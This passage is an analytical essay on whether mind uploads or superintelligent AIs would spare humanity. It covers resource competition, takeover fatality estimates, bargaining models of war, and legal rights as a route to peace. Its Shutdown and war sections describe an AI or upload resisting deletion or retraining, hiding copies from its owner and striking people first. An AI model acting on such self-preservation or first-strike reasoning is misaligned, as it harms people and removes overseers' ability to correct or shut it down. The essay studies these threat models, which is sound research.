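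Solar panels on the ground would mostly avoid the heat problem, because Earth would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway, but they need land. Panels that turn a fifth of the sunlight into electricity supply about 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Six doublings would require 32 million square kilometres of panels, slightly more than the area of Africa. After a little over eight doublings, they would cover all the land on Earth. Nuclear power or energy beamed down from space would take much less land, but all the energy they supplied would add heat.

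Uploads could avoid both problems by moving their computers into space. They would have some reason to, since hot air makes cooling harder. The reason would be weak at first, because today's chips run hot enough that another ten degrees of warming, though disastrous for farmers, would only be a nuisance for uploads.

Collectors around the Sun would affect people much later than waste heat would. Evenly spread collectors would block a tenth of Earth's sunlight only about three doublings before they surrounded the Sun. That loss would cool Earth by seven or eight degrees, not counting feedbacks.

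Some of Earth's resources would be attractive to an upload only early in its expansion. At Benson-Tilsen and Soares's figure of 10<sup>8</sup> joules per square metre, all the living matter on land holds about 1.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> joules. That is 24 years of humanity's present energy use, but the Sun puts out as much in about 40 microseconds. An upload trying to expand quickly might burn the forests to build its first thousand factories, but once it had built collectors around the Sun, it would gain almost nothing from burning them.

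### Land, incomes and property

Uploads could also deprive people of land by outbidding them for it. A hectare of wheat yields about 3.5 tonnes a year, enough calories for 13 people. The same hectare fully covered with solar panels would supply about 400 kilowatts, enough for some 570 H100s. If a mind needs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, those chips could run more than 1,100 uploads, which together could earn far more than the wheat is worth and so outbid farmers for the land. But on Sandberg and Bostrom's low estimate of what an upload needs, the hectare would run only one. In that case, people would be at little risk of losing land this way until chips became much more efficient.

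Data centres have already caused disputes of this kind over electricity. AI chips draw only about one per cent of the world's power, but data centres tend to cluster in a few places. PJM, the company that runs the grid for about 67 million people in the eastern United States, pays power stations to be available when demand is high. For the year that began in June 2026 it pays $329 a day per megawatt, compared with $29 two years earlier. PJM's independent market monitor blames data centres for much of the rise. Households pay part of it through their bills, although the companies that built the data centres want electricity and have nothing against them.

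Whether people could afford higher prices depends on what they own. Hanson expected total wealth to grow even as wages fell, so someone who held an average mixture of assets could stop working and still get richer. This would require people to own shares in the firms that lend to uploads, and uploads to spend a large part of their wages repaying the loans. Hanson suggested that people trade some of their future wages for shares in investment funds while those wages were still worth something. He predicted that many wouldn't, and would later ask politicians to fix their mistake.

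Having more money may not be enough, however, if land becomes scarce. Suppose the economy doubles every year, and competition for land makes the price of food double with it. A woman has savings worth 100 years of food. If her investments also double every year, they just keep pace with prices, so she can eat for 100 years. If they grow by 80 per cent a year instead, which would be a very high return today, her money runs out after 23 years. If they grow about one per cent faster than the price of food, she can live on them forever. She would be safest if she owned the field that feeds her, because its price wouldn't matter to her unless she sold it.

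Most people own no such field and have little savings, and the sociologist James Hughes thought Hanson had not taken this seriously. In their 2006 exchange, Hughes said he would fight for a basic income, limits on how many copies uploads could make, and rules to slow the transition. Hanson replied that if uploads were cheap, most humans would lose their jobs in any case. He guessed that an upload might earn a dollar a year without regulation, and doubted any law could raise this above ten dollars.

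At such wages, if a biological person needs $1,000 a year to live, the same money would keep a thousand uploads alive. Hanson pointed out in 1994 that taxing uploads to support humans would therefore take from the poor and give to the relatively rich. He thought the higher cost of keeping a human alive should count for something, but for much less if the human had turned down the chance to upload and become cheaper to help. Hughes partly agreed that people who refused an upgrade would have a weak claim to special treatment, although he wanted a more attractive way for the two groups to live together. People who refused to upload might therefore lose public support long before anyone threatened them with force.

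All of this assumes that uploads respect property. Hanson compared the risk of uploads seizing it to the risk of the young refusing to pay the pensions of the old, or of short people killing all the tall ones. Such revolts are rare because members of each group have friends and business in the other, and because nobody knows who would be attacked next. Violence is more common between groups that live apart. He therefore advised people to live and work among uploads and share banks and markets with them, and warned against treating uploads as property or banishing them to space or the sea.

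This is sensible advice, but hard to follow if the uploads are fast. An upload running a thousand times faster than a human brain could hardly have a conversation with its human neighbours. It might still depend on the same courts and contracts as they do, which would give it a reason to keep those institutions working.

### The share of resources that people take up

Writers on AI have debated at length whether a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the rest of the solar system is so large. Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> of the Sun's light, less than a two-billionth. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky compares this to the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, which is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to send you $77, but he would do it only if he wanted to, not just because he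 is rich.

Nate Soares, who built the bit universe with Benson-Tilsen, applies its lesson to the real universe in *But why would the AI kill us?* He argues that an indifferent AI doesn't have to choose between the Sun and the biosphere, because it can take both.

Both arguments also apply to an indifferent upload. They refute the simplest version of Stross's case, that abundant resources are enough to keep people safe, but they don't show that a superintelligence would be indifferent. Yudkowsky also points out that a mind that cared about people would not need a large solar system to keep them alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 800 gigawatts, about 1/200,000 of the sunlight that strikes Earth.

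The simplest way to spare Earth is to leave a hole in the shell of collectors, but this would cost more than Yudkowsky's $77. The Sun is much wider than Earth, so people would see only a small part of it through a hole the width of Earth. For full daylight, a shell at Mercury's distance would need a gap about 860,000 kilometres wide that followed Earth around its orbit. One part in 73,000 of the Sun's light would escape through the gap, and the same share of Arnault's wealth would be $2.3 million. Nearly all of this light would miss Earth, however, and a second layer of collectors further out could catch most of it.

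Soares expects the biosphere to freeze if the collectors leave no gap for sunlight to reach Earth. It might not, because the collectors would have to release the energy they absorbed. If they radiated it evenly in all directions, Earth would receive as much energy as before, but as infrared, and the surface might settle at around 5 °C. Plants can't grow in infrared light, so people would still lose their crops unless someone provided lamps.

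A very ambitious superintelligence might take the Sun apart for raw material. *On Eating the Sun* observes that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years, and that the theoretical limit on a computer's speed is proportional to the computer's energy, most of which is in its mass. To spare Earth, an upload that used the Sun this way would have to supply light and heat from another source, although the amount would still be tiny compared with what it gained.

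Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Soares that the argument from indifference is weak because sparing people would take so few resources. He estimated that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on things they care about only slightly, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. Christiano thought that an AI with even a trace of concern for people would therefore spare them, and that nobody had a theory of AI psychology good enough to rule out such concern.

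Yudkowsky answers the suggestion that a rich mind might do something kind at random. If Arnault handed out $77 at a time for no particular reason, he would run out of money before paying for three billion things, and there are far more possible things than that. But humanity would not be an arbitrary choice. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* compares it to a civilisation of intelligent octopuses discovered on Earth. Most people would not let the octopuses die out if saving them was safe and almost free. The essay also argues that farm animals suffer because people benefit from them, whereas a mature superintelligence would have no use for humans and so no reason to keep them in misery.

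An AI's slight concern for humans could still turn out badly for them. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page in the online supplement to Soares and Yudkowsky's book, answers that they won't "in the way that matters". Being nice 95 per cent of the time does not necessarily make an AI 95 per cent nice. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but he expects it to build an improved imitation of them. He notes that people who decided to preserve nature might well remake it to suit their taste, for example by ending the suffering of wild animals.

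Ryan Greenblatt estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's resources. Keeping people alive in shelters while industry boiled the oceans would take less, and keeping them only as uploads perhaps a trillionth. Greenblatt counts forced uploading as death if the person would not accept it even on reflection. A superintelligence that was once a biological person, and was glad to have uploaded, might instead see uploading as an obvious improvement for everyone else. Scanning everyone could seem to it both the kindest option and the one that takes the fewest resources, and people who had refused would then lose the biological lives they wanted to keep.

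Even a mind with no concern for people might preserve them if it expected someone else to reward it for doing so. Greenblatt and Christiano both consider this possible. The AI might one day meet aliens who care about the species it replaced, or it might suspect that it is in a simulation run by someone who rewards kindness. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states to sell to aliens, but says this is hardly what people have in mind when they ask to be left alone. These arguments apply equally to an indifferent upload, but they depend on aliens or simulators whose existence nobody can confirm, and they might only lead the upload to store people's brain states, which is a poor substitute for letting them live on Earth.

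### What a delay costs

Christiano and Greenblatt both think that sparing people would mainly delay a superintelligence's expansion. Expanding as fast as possible will ruin Earth's climate, so a superintelligence that wants to keep Earth habitable has to hold back until it can work elsewhere. Christiano guesses that the delay would be "more like a month than a year". Greenblatt says it would probably be less than a month, and very likely less than a year.

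The delay depends on how fast industry grows in space. Suppose uploads stop expanding on Earth after six doublings, when their waste heat is about one per cent of absorbed sunlight, and do the next seven in space, where each takes twice as long. They would finish seven Earth doubling times later than uploads that did all 13 on Earth. That is seven weeks if industry on Earth doubles every week, seven months if every month, and seven years if every year. An estimate of one month therefore requires either very fast growth or a very easy move to space.

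Even a seven-year delay would reduce the volume of space that a superintelligence could eventually reach by only about a billionth. Space is expanding at an increasing rate, so distant galaxies continually move out of reach. A ship leaving now at almost the speed of light could reach anything within about 16.5 billion light years, and each year of delay reduces this distance by one light year. For such small changes, the fraction of volume lost is three times the fraction of distance lost, which is about 1.8 × 10<sup>−10</sup> a year, or 1.5 × 10<sup>−11</sup> a month.

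For an upload that plans to settle the universe, the delay matters far more than the sunlight. About four billion galaxies are within reach, each with perhaps a hundred billion stars. A month's delay would lose six billion stars, while letting Earth keep its sunlight would give up less than a billionth of one star's output. For an upload that intends to stay in the solar system, the sunlight matters more. The Sun will shine for about another five billion years, so a month's delay would lose a sixty-billionth of its remaining output. Letting Earth keep its sunlight for all that time would give up 27 times as much.

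Six billion stars is a large loss if one counts stars instead of percentages. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes tried to imagine an AI that cared just enough to keep people alive, one that loses one point for each human it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it can use. Killing eight billion people would lose it eight billion points, far more than it would gain from the solar system. The commenter concluded that it would slow its expansion to save them, but on these figures it would accept a delay of only about an hour, because a month's delay would lose it six trillion points.

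A slight concern for people is therefore enough to spare them only if it makes up a large enough share of everything the upload values. If an upload devotes a billionth of its resources to people's welfare, that share would cover the loss from delaying expansion by several years. If it gives each person a fixed value and also values every additional star, the universe is so large that the stars lost in a month's delay outweigh the people. An upload whose goals could be fully met with limited resources would not have this problem, since it would have no use for most of the stars.

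Greenblatt names other cases in which slight concern wouldn't protect people. A mind might never get around to such a small priority, as often happens in human organisations. Several superintelligences might be in an industrial race that they cannot agree to stop. Christiano considers such conflict the most likely reason for people to die after an AI takeover. To see why, suppose two equally strong groups of uploads double their industry every month. If both wait a month for the sake of people on Earth, each loses 1.5 × 10<sup>−11</sup> of its future. If only one waits, the other becomes twice its size, and the waiting group's share of their combined industry falls from a half to a third. Soares doesn't expect long races, because he thinks a single AI could win too quickly.

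Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI would have some small motive to spare people at about 85 per cent, and the commenter puts it at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Neither has data to support the figure. Overall, Greenblatt estimates that industrial expansion would kill a large fraction of humanity in about a quarter of AI takeovers. He explicitly leaves out futures in which emulated minds hold much of the power, so his probabilities don't apply to uploads. His estimates of what an AI would give up to spare people still apply, because a hectare of land or a month of delay is the same whether the mind started as a program or as a person.

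The remaining exception on Greenblatt's list is impatience, which may matter more for uploads than for AI. People generally prefer to have good things sooner. Suppose an upload inherits this preference and values everything one per cent less for each year of waiting it experiences. If it runs a thousand times faster than a biological brain, a month's delay that would hardly matter to a patient mind feels like 83 years to the upload and reduces the value of whatever comes afterwards by more than half.

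Hanson wrote in 1994 that space colonisation would seem "slower and more forbidding" to fast uploads. A probe takes about seven months to reach Mars, which would feel to them like nearly 600 years. Earth's land and power stations are available at once, so an impatient upload might prefer to fight over them even though the rest of the solar system was unused. But it would also have less reason to expand. Hanson wrote that interest rates would seem smaller to fast uploads. Even in an economy that doubles every month, an investment would grow by only about 0.8 per cent per subjective year, too little for a mind that discounts the future by one per cent over the same period. Greenblatt similarly expects impatient AIs to care less about taking over and to be more willing to make deals with people.

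An upload could also avoid the long wait by running slowly or switching itself off until the factories in space were ready. It would then have to trust the uploads that were still running.

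## Reasons to harm people before resources run short

An upload that switched itself off would have to trust the others even if the solar system were almost untouched. Stross's premise that only competition for resources gives anyone a reason to do harm leaves out the fear of what others might do. However much computing power an upload has, people might switch it off or create a second superintelligence that turns out to be its enemy. Both fears are likely to be strongest soon after the first upload, when the upload is weakest and unused matter is most plentiful.

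### Shutdown

A new upload runs on a computer that somebody owns, with a power supply that somebody controls. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) analyse this situation for an AI that is about as capable as people but has different goals from its owner. The owner will want to replace or retrain it, since a system that shares 40 per cent of the owner's goals is worth much less than one that shares 80 per cent. The AI can't achieve its own goals once replaced, so it has a reason to resist, whatever those goals are.

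The AI's conflict with the company that owns it becomes dangerous for everyone else because the law treats AI as property, so the police and even the army would side with the company. The company benefits from shutting the AI down, but the AI might retaliate against anybody it expects to help the company. Salib and Goldstein also argue that a limited attack makes little sense. An AI that killed only the chief executive who wanted to delete it would then face everybody else, so it would do better to permanently disable all its potential enemies.

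The argument applies to an upload as long as somebody has the power to delete it. A company that had paid for the scan and the hardware might well prefer a more compliant version, such as an earlier backup. But because an upload is a file, it could protect itself without violence by hiding a copy where its owner can't reach it. This would harm nobody, though the authorities might mistake it for the first step of an attack.

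Perhaps a mind could be indifferent to being switched off. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training AI agents to have preferences only between courses of events in which they run for the same length of time. He proves that under some further conditions such an agent ignores how likely an early shutdown is, which would leave it no reason to prevent one. But the proposal is for minds that somebody trains, while an upload starts with the preferences of the person it came from, and most people would rather not die.

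### Rivals

Soares gives a different reason in *But why would the AI kill us?*. People who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might endanger the first even if people themselves do not. Soares thinks taking people apart would be easier than protecting everything from whatever they build next, or than watching them closely enough that nobody could work on a rival in secret. Den Otter also worried about superintelligences with hostile goals.

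Christiano disagreed in the comments. He estimated that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humanity to much less than one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter suggested assigning several superintelligent police AIs to every human, and thought running them would take little energy compared with keeping the humans alive. Both replies assume that the superintelligence already has reliable machines everywhere. Christiano accepted that a weak AI might kill a lot of people, either by carrying out threats or because it had no other way to make sure they were harmless.

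An upload might be able to prevent new uploads more easily than Soares's AI could prevent new AIs. Scanning a brain with present methods takes a great many electron microscopes, which an upload could guard or destroy far more easily than it could kill eight billion people. But a rival could also be an AI, which needs only chips and software.

A new upload has most to fear from rivals when capacity grows slowly or when rivals start soon after it. Suppose the first upload's capacity doubles every month, and a rival starts a year later and grows at the same rate. The rival will always have 1/4,096 of the first upload's capacity. If the rival starts only a month later, it will always have half. If capacity doubles once a year, a rival that starts a month later will always have 94 per cent.

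### Why enemies usually make a deal

Fear alone is not a good reason to attack, and most enemies never go to war. The political scientist James Fearon published an influential explanation of this in 1995. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) describes how the theory of war has since changed from explaining war as the pursuit of victory by states to explaining it as a failure of bargaining.

The theory starts from the fact that war destroys things both sides want. Suppose humans and an upload dispute 100 units of something they can divide. The units could stand for control over who may upload next, or over the computers the upload runs on, as well as for matter or energy. A war would destroy 20 units and give the other 80 to the winner. If humans have a 90 per cent chance of winning, war would give them 72 units on average and the upload 8. A peaceful split saves the 20 units that war would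 destroy, so both sides do better than they would by fighting if humans get between 72 and 92 units and the upload gets the rest.

In general, if one side wins with probability *p* and war destroys a fraction *d* of the total, both sides prefer a deal in which that side's share is between

*p*(1 − *d*) and 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).

The distance between the two limits is exactly *d*, so the more destructive a war would be, the more room there is for a deal, no matter how much the two sides dislike each other's goals. Even a weak upload can get something, because fighting it would destroy more than it asks for.

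For a split to satisfy both sides, they have to agree roughly on who would win a fight. If humans put their chance of winning at 90 per cent and the upload puts its own at 50, humans want at least 72 units and the upload wants at least 40. That adds up to 112 units, and there are only 100 to divide.

### When nobody can trust a promise

A deal can also fail when both sides know the odds of winning a war, if the balance of power is about to change. Suppose humans and the upload have 100 units to divide in each of two periods, now and later. A war now would decide who gets the units in both periods, and destroy 20 units in each. Humans have a 90 per cent chance of winning now. If they wait, the upload will improve itself until it has a 90 per cent chance.

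| What happens | Humans get | The upload gets |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 144 | 16 |
| Humans get 80 and the upload 20 in each period | 160 | 40 |
| Humans get all 100 now and as much as they can later | 128 | 72 |

The deal in the second row is better for both sides than war, but the upload won't keep it. In the later period, the upload could expect 72 units from a war, so it will no longer accept 20. Humans can foresee that they will get at most 28 units then, whatever the upload promises today. Even if it let them have everything in the meantime, they would end up with 128 units. A war now is worth 144 to them, so they attack.

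The same figures give the upload a reason to attack first. It knows that humans do better by attacking than by waiting, so it can't trust their promises either. If it waits to be attacked, it can expect 16 units. Suppose a surprise attack would raise its chance of winning from 10 to 20 per cent. It could then expect 32, so it attacks first even though it will probably lose. It would have preferred the 40 units in the second row. Each side attacks because it can't count on what the other will do later, although neither is greedy or short of anything.

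A smaller shift in power would not have this effect. If the upload's chance rose only from 10 to 20 per cent, humans could get up to 184 units by waiting, and a deal would hold. With these figures, humans attack only if they expect the upload's chance to exceed 70 per cent later. But the later period may be much longer than the present one. If the later period counts for ten times as much, humans attack if they expect the chance to exceed 38.5 per cent.

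An upload that expects a rival can be in the same position as the humans in the example, strong now but weaker later. Suppose it has a 60 per cent chance of defeating everyone else now, but would have only a 10 per cent chance once the rival arrived. War now is worth 96 units to it, and waiting is worth at most 128. But if the later period counts for ten times as much, war is worth 528 units and waiting at most 380. Although patience makes the AI in Thompson's model more restrained, since it has future income to protect, it makes the upload more dangerous here because the upload has a long future to lose.

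### Goldstein on war between humans and AI

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining theory to AI with roughly human abilities. He leaves out much stronger systems because the theory doesn't apply to them, just as it doesn't apply to people who step on anthills. A new upload fits his assumptions fairly well, because it starts with human abilities and much less power than humans have.

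Goldstein expects humans and AIs to disagree about who would win a war between them. Nobody has fought such a war, and an AI's score on a test of knowledge is weak evidence of how it would do in one. Each side may bluff. Humans may also assume that AIs will always be docile, and so see no need to bargain. Most of this applies to uploads. Nobody can yet tell from a map of a brain what the mind in it can do, and outsiders might not know how many copies an upload had made of itself. Goldstein's point that AIs may analyse evidence very differently from people applies less to an upload, at least until it has altered its own mind.

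He also thinks AI's power will grow quickly and unevenly. More data and computing improve AI steadily, but some abilities appear suddenly, and AI that improves itself could speed the process up. Later work by Fearon, as Goldstein reports it, suggests rational parties can often adjust their deals to a gradual shift in power, so sudden jumps are the most dangerous. An upload's power might jump further than an AI company's usually does, because an upload that gained control of a large data centre could fill it with copies of itself within days.

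Human history has similar cases. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from developing nuclear weapons, and some historians think Germany went to war in 1914 because it expected Russia to become stronger.

Some deals between humans and a new upload would change the balance of power. An upload that accepts an off switch becomes weaker in every later dispute with whoever holds the switch. People who let the upload improve itself become weaker in later disputes with it, and even a compromise that allows a little self-improvement shifts power a little. Compromise is therefore much harder over off switches and self-improvement, the two things they are most likely to argue about, than it is over money.

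If war did break out, Goldstein doubts that the two sides could keep it limited. In his example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore does better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Human enemies often manage this by respecting obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the difference between soldiers and civilians. But AIs have no cities that humans could spare in return for AIs sparing theirs, and the AIs' computers may be in the middle of human cities. Uploads would remember the purpose of such boundaries, but they would have the same difficulty keeping a war limited.

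Goldstein suggests measuring AI's abilities better, so that the two sides could agree on who would win, and limiting how fast those abilities grow, so that promises would be easier to trust. He also suggests giving AIs their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that there would be a border to respect, whereas Hanson advises living among uploads. Goldstein also proposes letting AIs take part in democratic politics, because democracies rarely fight each other. This would be awkward with uploads, because one that could copy itself a million times in a week could win elections unless the copies had to share a vote.

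### Legal rights as a way to keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein look for a legal solution. They begin with a game in which an AI and humanity each choose whether to attack or ignore the other. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI attacks** | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| **The AI ignores humans** | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

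This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets a payoff of 1,000. Each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't deter it, because it already expects people to switch it off.

The most obvious remedy is a right not to be deleted. Owners could still make the AI work for them all day, but it would be better off than before. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an AI that obeys under these conditions gets a payoff of 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to a war, and humans prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone. But humans are safe only while they exploit the AI, because it would do better to attack them if they left it alone.

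The right is also fragile. Humans must give the AI more than 1,000 to make it obey, but must keep more than 3,000 for themselves or exploiting it is no longer worthwhile. They can do both if attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 5,000, but not if it is worth only 3,999, in which case the right achieves nothing. Humans could also take the right away later. The AI would have good reason to expect this, since whatever it gains from the right is a loss to humans, and it is getting stronger.

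Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend giving AIs the rights that corporations already have to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Courts could not enforce a contract in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other, because the loser could not sue, but they can enforce billions of small contracts, such as one in which an AI supplies a cancer drug in return for computing time. Each trade leaves both sides a little better off, and Salib and Goldstein argue that the value of trading for many years soon exceeds anything either side could win by force. Fines can also deter an AI that owns property.

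Their own payoffs show how much trade could help. Suppose trade adds 3,000 to what each side gets from peace, raising it to 6,000. Peace is then worth more than attacking a peaceful opponent, which gets 5,000. But if the opponent is about to attack, attacking still gets 1,000 and ignoring still gets nothing. So peace is the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more likely than not to keep it. If trade adds 11,000, a little over a 10 per cent chance is enough. A lot of trade can therefore make peace the better choice even for a side that thinks an attack is likely, though it doesn't remove the fear of a first strike.

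The larger difficulty is that the gains from trade may not last. Because of comparative advantage, Salib and Goldstein expect people to have something to offer for longer than many assume. But comparative advantage does not protect anyone whose land and energy the upload could put to better use. Salib and Goldstein limit their proposal to AIs of moderate power, and they admit that far stronger systems might need nothing from people. A patient upload might keep its contracts only as long as it needed the courts. It could also spend its earnings on hardware, which would speed up the shift in power that humans fear. Salib and Goldstein think the worry that AIs will use their rights to gain power is less serious than it looks, because AIs with such rights have more reason to stay peaceful.

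They also treat humanity as a single player, but one frightened owner could switch an upload off even if everyone else wanted to trade with it. Uploads might get legal protection sooner than AIs, since they would come from people who already had rights and property. But if an upload had many copies, the law would have to determine which of them owned the original person's property.

### Dependence on people and the value of waiting

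In the example with two periods, the upload attacked first with only a 20 per cent chance of winning. Real uploads would have strong reasons not to attack at such odds. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considers AIs that could plausibly defeat humanity but couldn't be confident of it. He argues that such an AI is less dangerous than a very powerful one because it is less likely to win and therefore also has less motive to try. Its motive depends on how much it can expect from cooperation compared with conflict.

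If a failed attack leaves the upload with nothing, it should attack only if

chance of winning > value of cooperation ÷ value of winning.

An upload that gets 60 per cent as much from cooperation as it would from victory has reason to attack only if its chance of winning is above 60 per cent. One with satiable goals might get 99 per cent of what it wants by cooperating, so it would have to be almost certain of winning. But if people work it like a slave and it gets 1 per cent, a 2 per cent chance is enough. People can make an attack less attractive by treating the upload well, as long as it believes they will continue.

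Victory would also be worth little to an upload that still depends on people for electricity and spare parts. If it killed them all, it would keep running only until the fuel or the parts ran out. Suppose winning a war now would therefore leave it with 10 units in each period instead of 80. A surprise attack with a 20 per cent chance of success would then be worth 4 units over two periods, down from 32. Humans could make it a better offer by giving it 3 units in each period, instead of the more than 16 they would have needed to give before.

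An upload that is getting stronger also gains by waiting. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* compares AIs in this position to people planning a revolution, who mostly avoid isolated, doomed attacks and wait until they have a real chance. In the example, the upload can expect at least 72 units later if people leave it alone until then, and 16 if they attack it in the meantime. Waiting is better than a surprise attack if the upload sees at least a 29 per cent chance that people will leave it alone. If it depends on people for power and repairs, a 3 per cent chance is enough.

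A fast upload may be even less inclined to strike first, because it is harder to surprise. If it runs a thousand times faster than a biological brain and sees someone set out on an hour's drive to the power station, it has six weeks of its own time to think of a response. It would have no such warning if someone could switch it off instantly.

However, an upload that waits may be planning to take most of the units later, which is why humans had a reason to attack it in the first place. Humans also lose more from each year of delay when the upload gains more from it. An upload could try to reassure them by accepting a limit on its hardware that outsiders could check, which would slow the shift in power without leaving its survival up to them. It would give up some of the expected gains from waiting, but this might still be better than a war it would probably lose.

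### How the danger changes over time

An upload faces the greatest threat on its first day, when it is least able to respond. The danger to people depends on how threatened the upload is, how able it is to respond, and what it would have left if it won a conflict with them.

| Motive | While it depends on people | Once it can supply itself | Once nobody can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of shutdown | Strong, but victory would be ruinous | Still strong, and victory is worth having | Almost gone |
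| Fear of rivals | Strong if others are close behind | Strong unless it has a long lead | Weak, because it can watch people cheaply |
| Fear that people will strike first | Strong if they expect it to outgrow them | Strongest, because this is their last chance | Gone, because they would lose |

These motives therefore seem most dangerous in the middle period, when the upload no longer needs people but is not yet safe from them. Den Otter expected superintelligences to eliminate their competitors however powerful they became, but an upload that nobody can threaten has little to gain by doing so. The early period, when the upload still needs people, isn't entirely safe. An upload that was certain it was about to be deleted would lose nothing by fighting, however badly it needed the power stations, and one that misjudged its chances might start a war that it couldn't survive even if it won.

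The length of the middle period depends on how fast the upload's industry grows. Suppose the upload can do without people once its industry is a thousandth the size of the world's present industry, and is safe from attack once its industry is as large as the world's is now. This dangerous middle period would then last about ten doublings, or ten years if its industry doubles every year and ten months if it doubles every month. Faster growth would shorten the period, but it would also make the shift in power more sudden, so each side would find it harder to believe the other's promises beforehand. In both cases, almost all of the matter and energy in the solar system would still be unused when the period ended.

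## Whether having been human changes the motives

Fear of deletion or of rivals could lead any mind to attack, whether people wrote it as a program or copied it from a brain. But an upload also starts with one person's attachments and morals. It remembers having a body, and most of the people it loves still have theirs. It inherits that person's grudges and ambitions too. The safety of people who have not uploaded depends on whether it would still care about them once it no longer needed them.

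### The dispute over altruism and selfishness

Den Otter thought that having been human would not change a superintelligence's motives. In a passage that Yudkowsky quoted in July 1999, he argued that people evolved altruism, honour and affection because they are weak and have to cooperate, and that a superintelligence that could do everything for itself would get rid of such feelings as soon as possible. In January 2000 he ranked a final goal such as pleasure first, survival second as a means to that goal, and altruism third as only a means to survival. He considered altruism "utterly obsolete" for a mind so far ahead that nobody threatens it.

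The reason evolution produced a feeling is different from what the feeling is about. Parents love their children because ancestors who loved theirs left more descendants, yet a father who learns that he will never have grandchildren doesn't stop loving his daughter. An upload that cares about people would judge any change to its mind by what it cares about now, so it would see losing that concern as a reason against the change. Only an upload that already valued people purely for their usefulness would be glad to lose that concern.

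Yudkowsky asked why selfishness was less arbitrary than honour, since evolution built both emotions into the brain. Den Otter answered that survival is a prerequisite for everything else. On 1 August Yudkowsky replied that it is a prerequisite for most goals but not all, since somebody who wants to maximise human pleasure might do best by dying in a raid on people who oppose that goal. Even if survival helped with every goal, it could still be only a means, as it would be for an upload that protected itself for the sake of its children, as parents do.

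Yudkowsky also argued against den Otter's wish to be among the first. If becoming a superintelligence might erase a person's concern for others, he wrote, it is equally likely to erase his concern for himself. The new mind might then replace itself with some more efficient mechanism, and den Otter would have gained nothing by being its starting point. Yudkowsky added that evidence for either loss would make the other much more likely. For example, each kind of concern might have a 50 per cent chance of surviving, but the two would usually survive or disappear together.

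| What survives | Chance | Result for the person who uploaded | Result for people who have not uploaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of concern | 40% | Lives on | They have a friend |
| Only concern for itself | 10% | Lives on | They face a selfish superintelligence |
| Only concern for others | 10% | Might sacrifice itself | They have a friend |
| Neither | 40% | Might overwrite itself | They face an indifferent superintelligence |

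If the upload has lost its concern for others, there is an 80 per cent chance that it has also lost its concern for itself. It is therefore unlikely to be the selfish survivor that den Otter hoped to become. This is a good reason not to fight to be the first to upload, but it doesn't make people who have not uploaded any safer. They are in danger in half of all cases, whether or not the two losses are related, because an indifferent mind can take their resources without being selfish.

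Den Otter accepted in theory that an uploaded mind could lose its concern for survival just as it could lose its altruism. He still thought survival would outlast altruism, because a mind with any goals has to exist to pursue them. Later work on convergent goals supports him. A mind that had lost both concerns would again conclude that it should protect itself, but it might never find a reason to care about people it did not need. However, it would protect itself only as a means to its new goals, whereas den Otter had said he wished to feel the glory of ascension personally.

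### Waiting for the second wave

Yudkowsky argued in July that if the first uploads are charitable, it is much safer to upload later. The first scans will probably be rough and destructive, and successful early uploads could help improve the method. Suppose a first volunteer has a 30 per cent chance of coming through with a sound mind. Someone who waits has a 90 per cent chance if the first uploads are charitable and none if they aren't. Waiting is then better if they are more than one-third likely to be charitable.

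Den Otter, who did not want to depend on anyone's charity, wrote in March 1999 that a rational person would delay the arrival of superintelligence at almost any cost until he himself could transcend. Michael Lorrey, another member of the list, objected that somebody has to be first, since nobody would ever upload if everyone refused to let anyone else go ahead. He thought the matter depended on whom one trusts.

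People who never want to upload can't protect themselves by uploading first, so they need at least some uploads to be well disposed towards them and to remain so. That goodwill could fail because the wrong person uploaded, because the upload changed itself, or because less charitable copies multiplied faster.

### Choosing whom to upload

Replying to Lorrey, Yudkowsky said that he would not trust any mind, including his own, unless he could see its source code. But he doubted that somebody as openly selfish as den Otter would ever get the chance to upload. A project capable of uploading someone would have to be huge, and he expected it to choose a person known for respecting other people's goals. He thought that if den Otter somehow paid for it all himself, someone would get scared and bomb his laboratories.

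The organisation might be less wise than this. People who can pay for an expensive project often want a say in who benefits, and wealth and ambition are not evidence of kindness. Even a kind person may be kind partly because of laws, friends and the need to get on with colleagues. Few people in history have held unchecked power for decades and used it well, although those who seek such power may be worse than average to begin with.

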